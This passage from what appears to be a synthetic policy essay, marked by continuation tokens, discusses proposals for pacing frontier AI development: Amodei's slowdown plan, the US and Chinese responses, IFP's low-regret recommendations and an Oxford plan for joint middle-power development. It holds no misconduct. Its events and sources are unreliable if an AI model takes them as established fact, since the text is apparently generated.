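President Trump rejected the slowdown within days, but two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord on outside auditors. Amodei counts the accord as support for steps like the first in his plan. So the administration has accepted a part of the plan that does not affect the lead, but refused the slowdown, which does. Without the administration's help, the companies cannot safely agree on a common pace, so each can only slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November.

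Beijing objected to the plan as a whole. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times said it was meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The plan does offer China a place in the third step, but China would first have to accept tighter chip controls and then negotiate from further behind, so it has little reason to welcome that sequence.

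Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks Amodei's language makes this worse. He doubts that China will negotiate after being called a "grave danger", and he cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. He admits that the study covered the public, not leaders. Xi still met Trump in November despite the new chip rules, which suggests that Beijing can overlook harsh words when it wants something. The language may matter more in democracies, where politicians have to defend a deal to voters who have heard for years that China cannot be trusted. Falcucci would start from the dangers both countries face, which Amodei could do without giving up any of the lead.

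### Preparing to slow down, or building a third project

Some people want to be able to slow down AI development but do not want to start slowing it now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP's response to the employees' letter, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose measures they think would be worth taking even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. They looked for measures that are cheap, do not slow the spread of existing AI and do not put careful laboratories or countries at a disadvantage. Their list includes making companies disclose more about automated research, funding verification technology, extending the lead over China and keeping diplomatic options open.

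Under this approach the government would first define thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move staff and compute from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the AI it already had. No company would slow down before crossing a threshold, so the lead would not shrink. Fist and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks.

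Their plan is easier to support than Amodei's because it postpones the hardest choice, but the delay is also its weakness. They report that AI's abilities in software development double about every seven months. If Congress waited for a company to cross a threshold before debating what to do, the models would have become more capable by the time it voted. Congress would have to write the thresholds, and the power to act on them, into law beforehand. The work on verification is worth funding whether leadership or agreement should come first, because a government that puts leadership first also needs to know whether China is keeping even a narrow agreement.

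A blueprint from Oxford would instead have middle powers such as Canada, France and Japan develop advanced AI jointly. Amodei's coalition would give these countries chips and protection but leave the frontier laboratories in the United States. Joint development would give them their own models, so an order from Washington like the one that suspended Fable 5 could not cut them off from advanced AI.

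A project of this kind could strengthen the lead of democracies while narrowing that of the United States, though American advocates tend to treat the two leads as one. It would need a very large number of chips, most of them American designs, but American chipmakers also need machines made by Dutch and Japanese companies. The project could also make the race worse by adding a competitor, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests. The middle powers could reduce that risk by opening their own laboratories to inspectors from the start. This would also let the United States and China study a working example of verification before either had to accept it at home.
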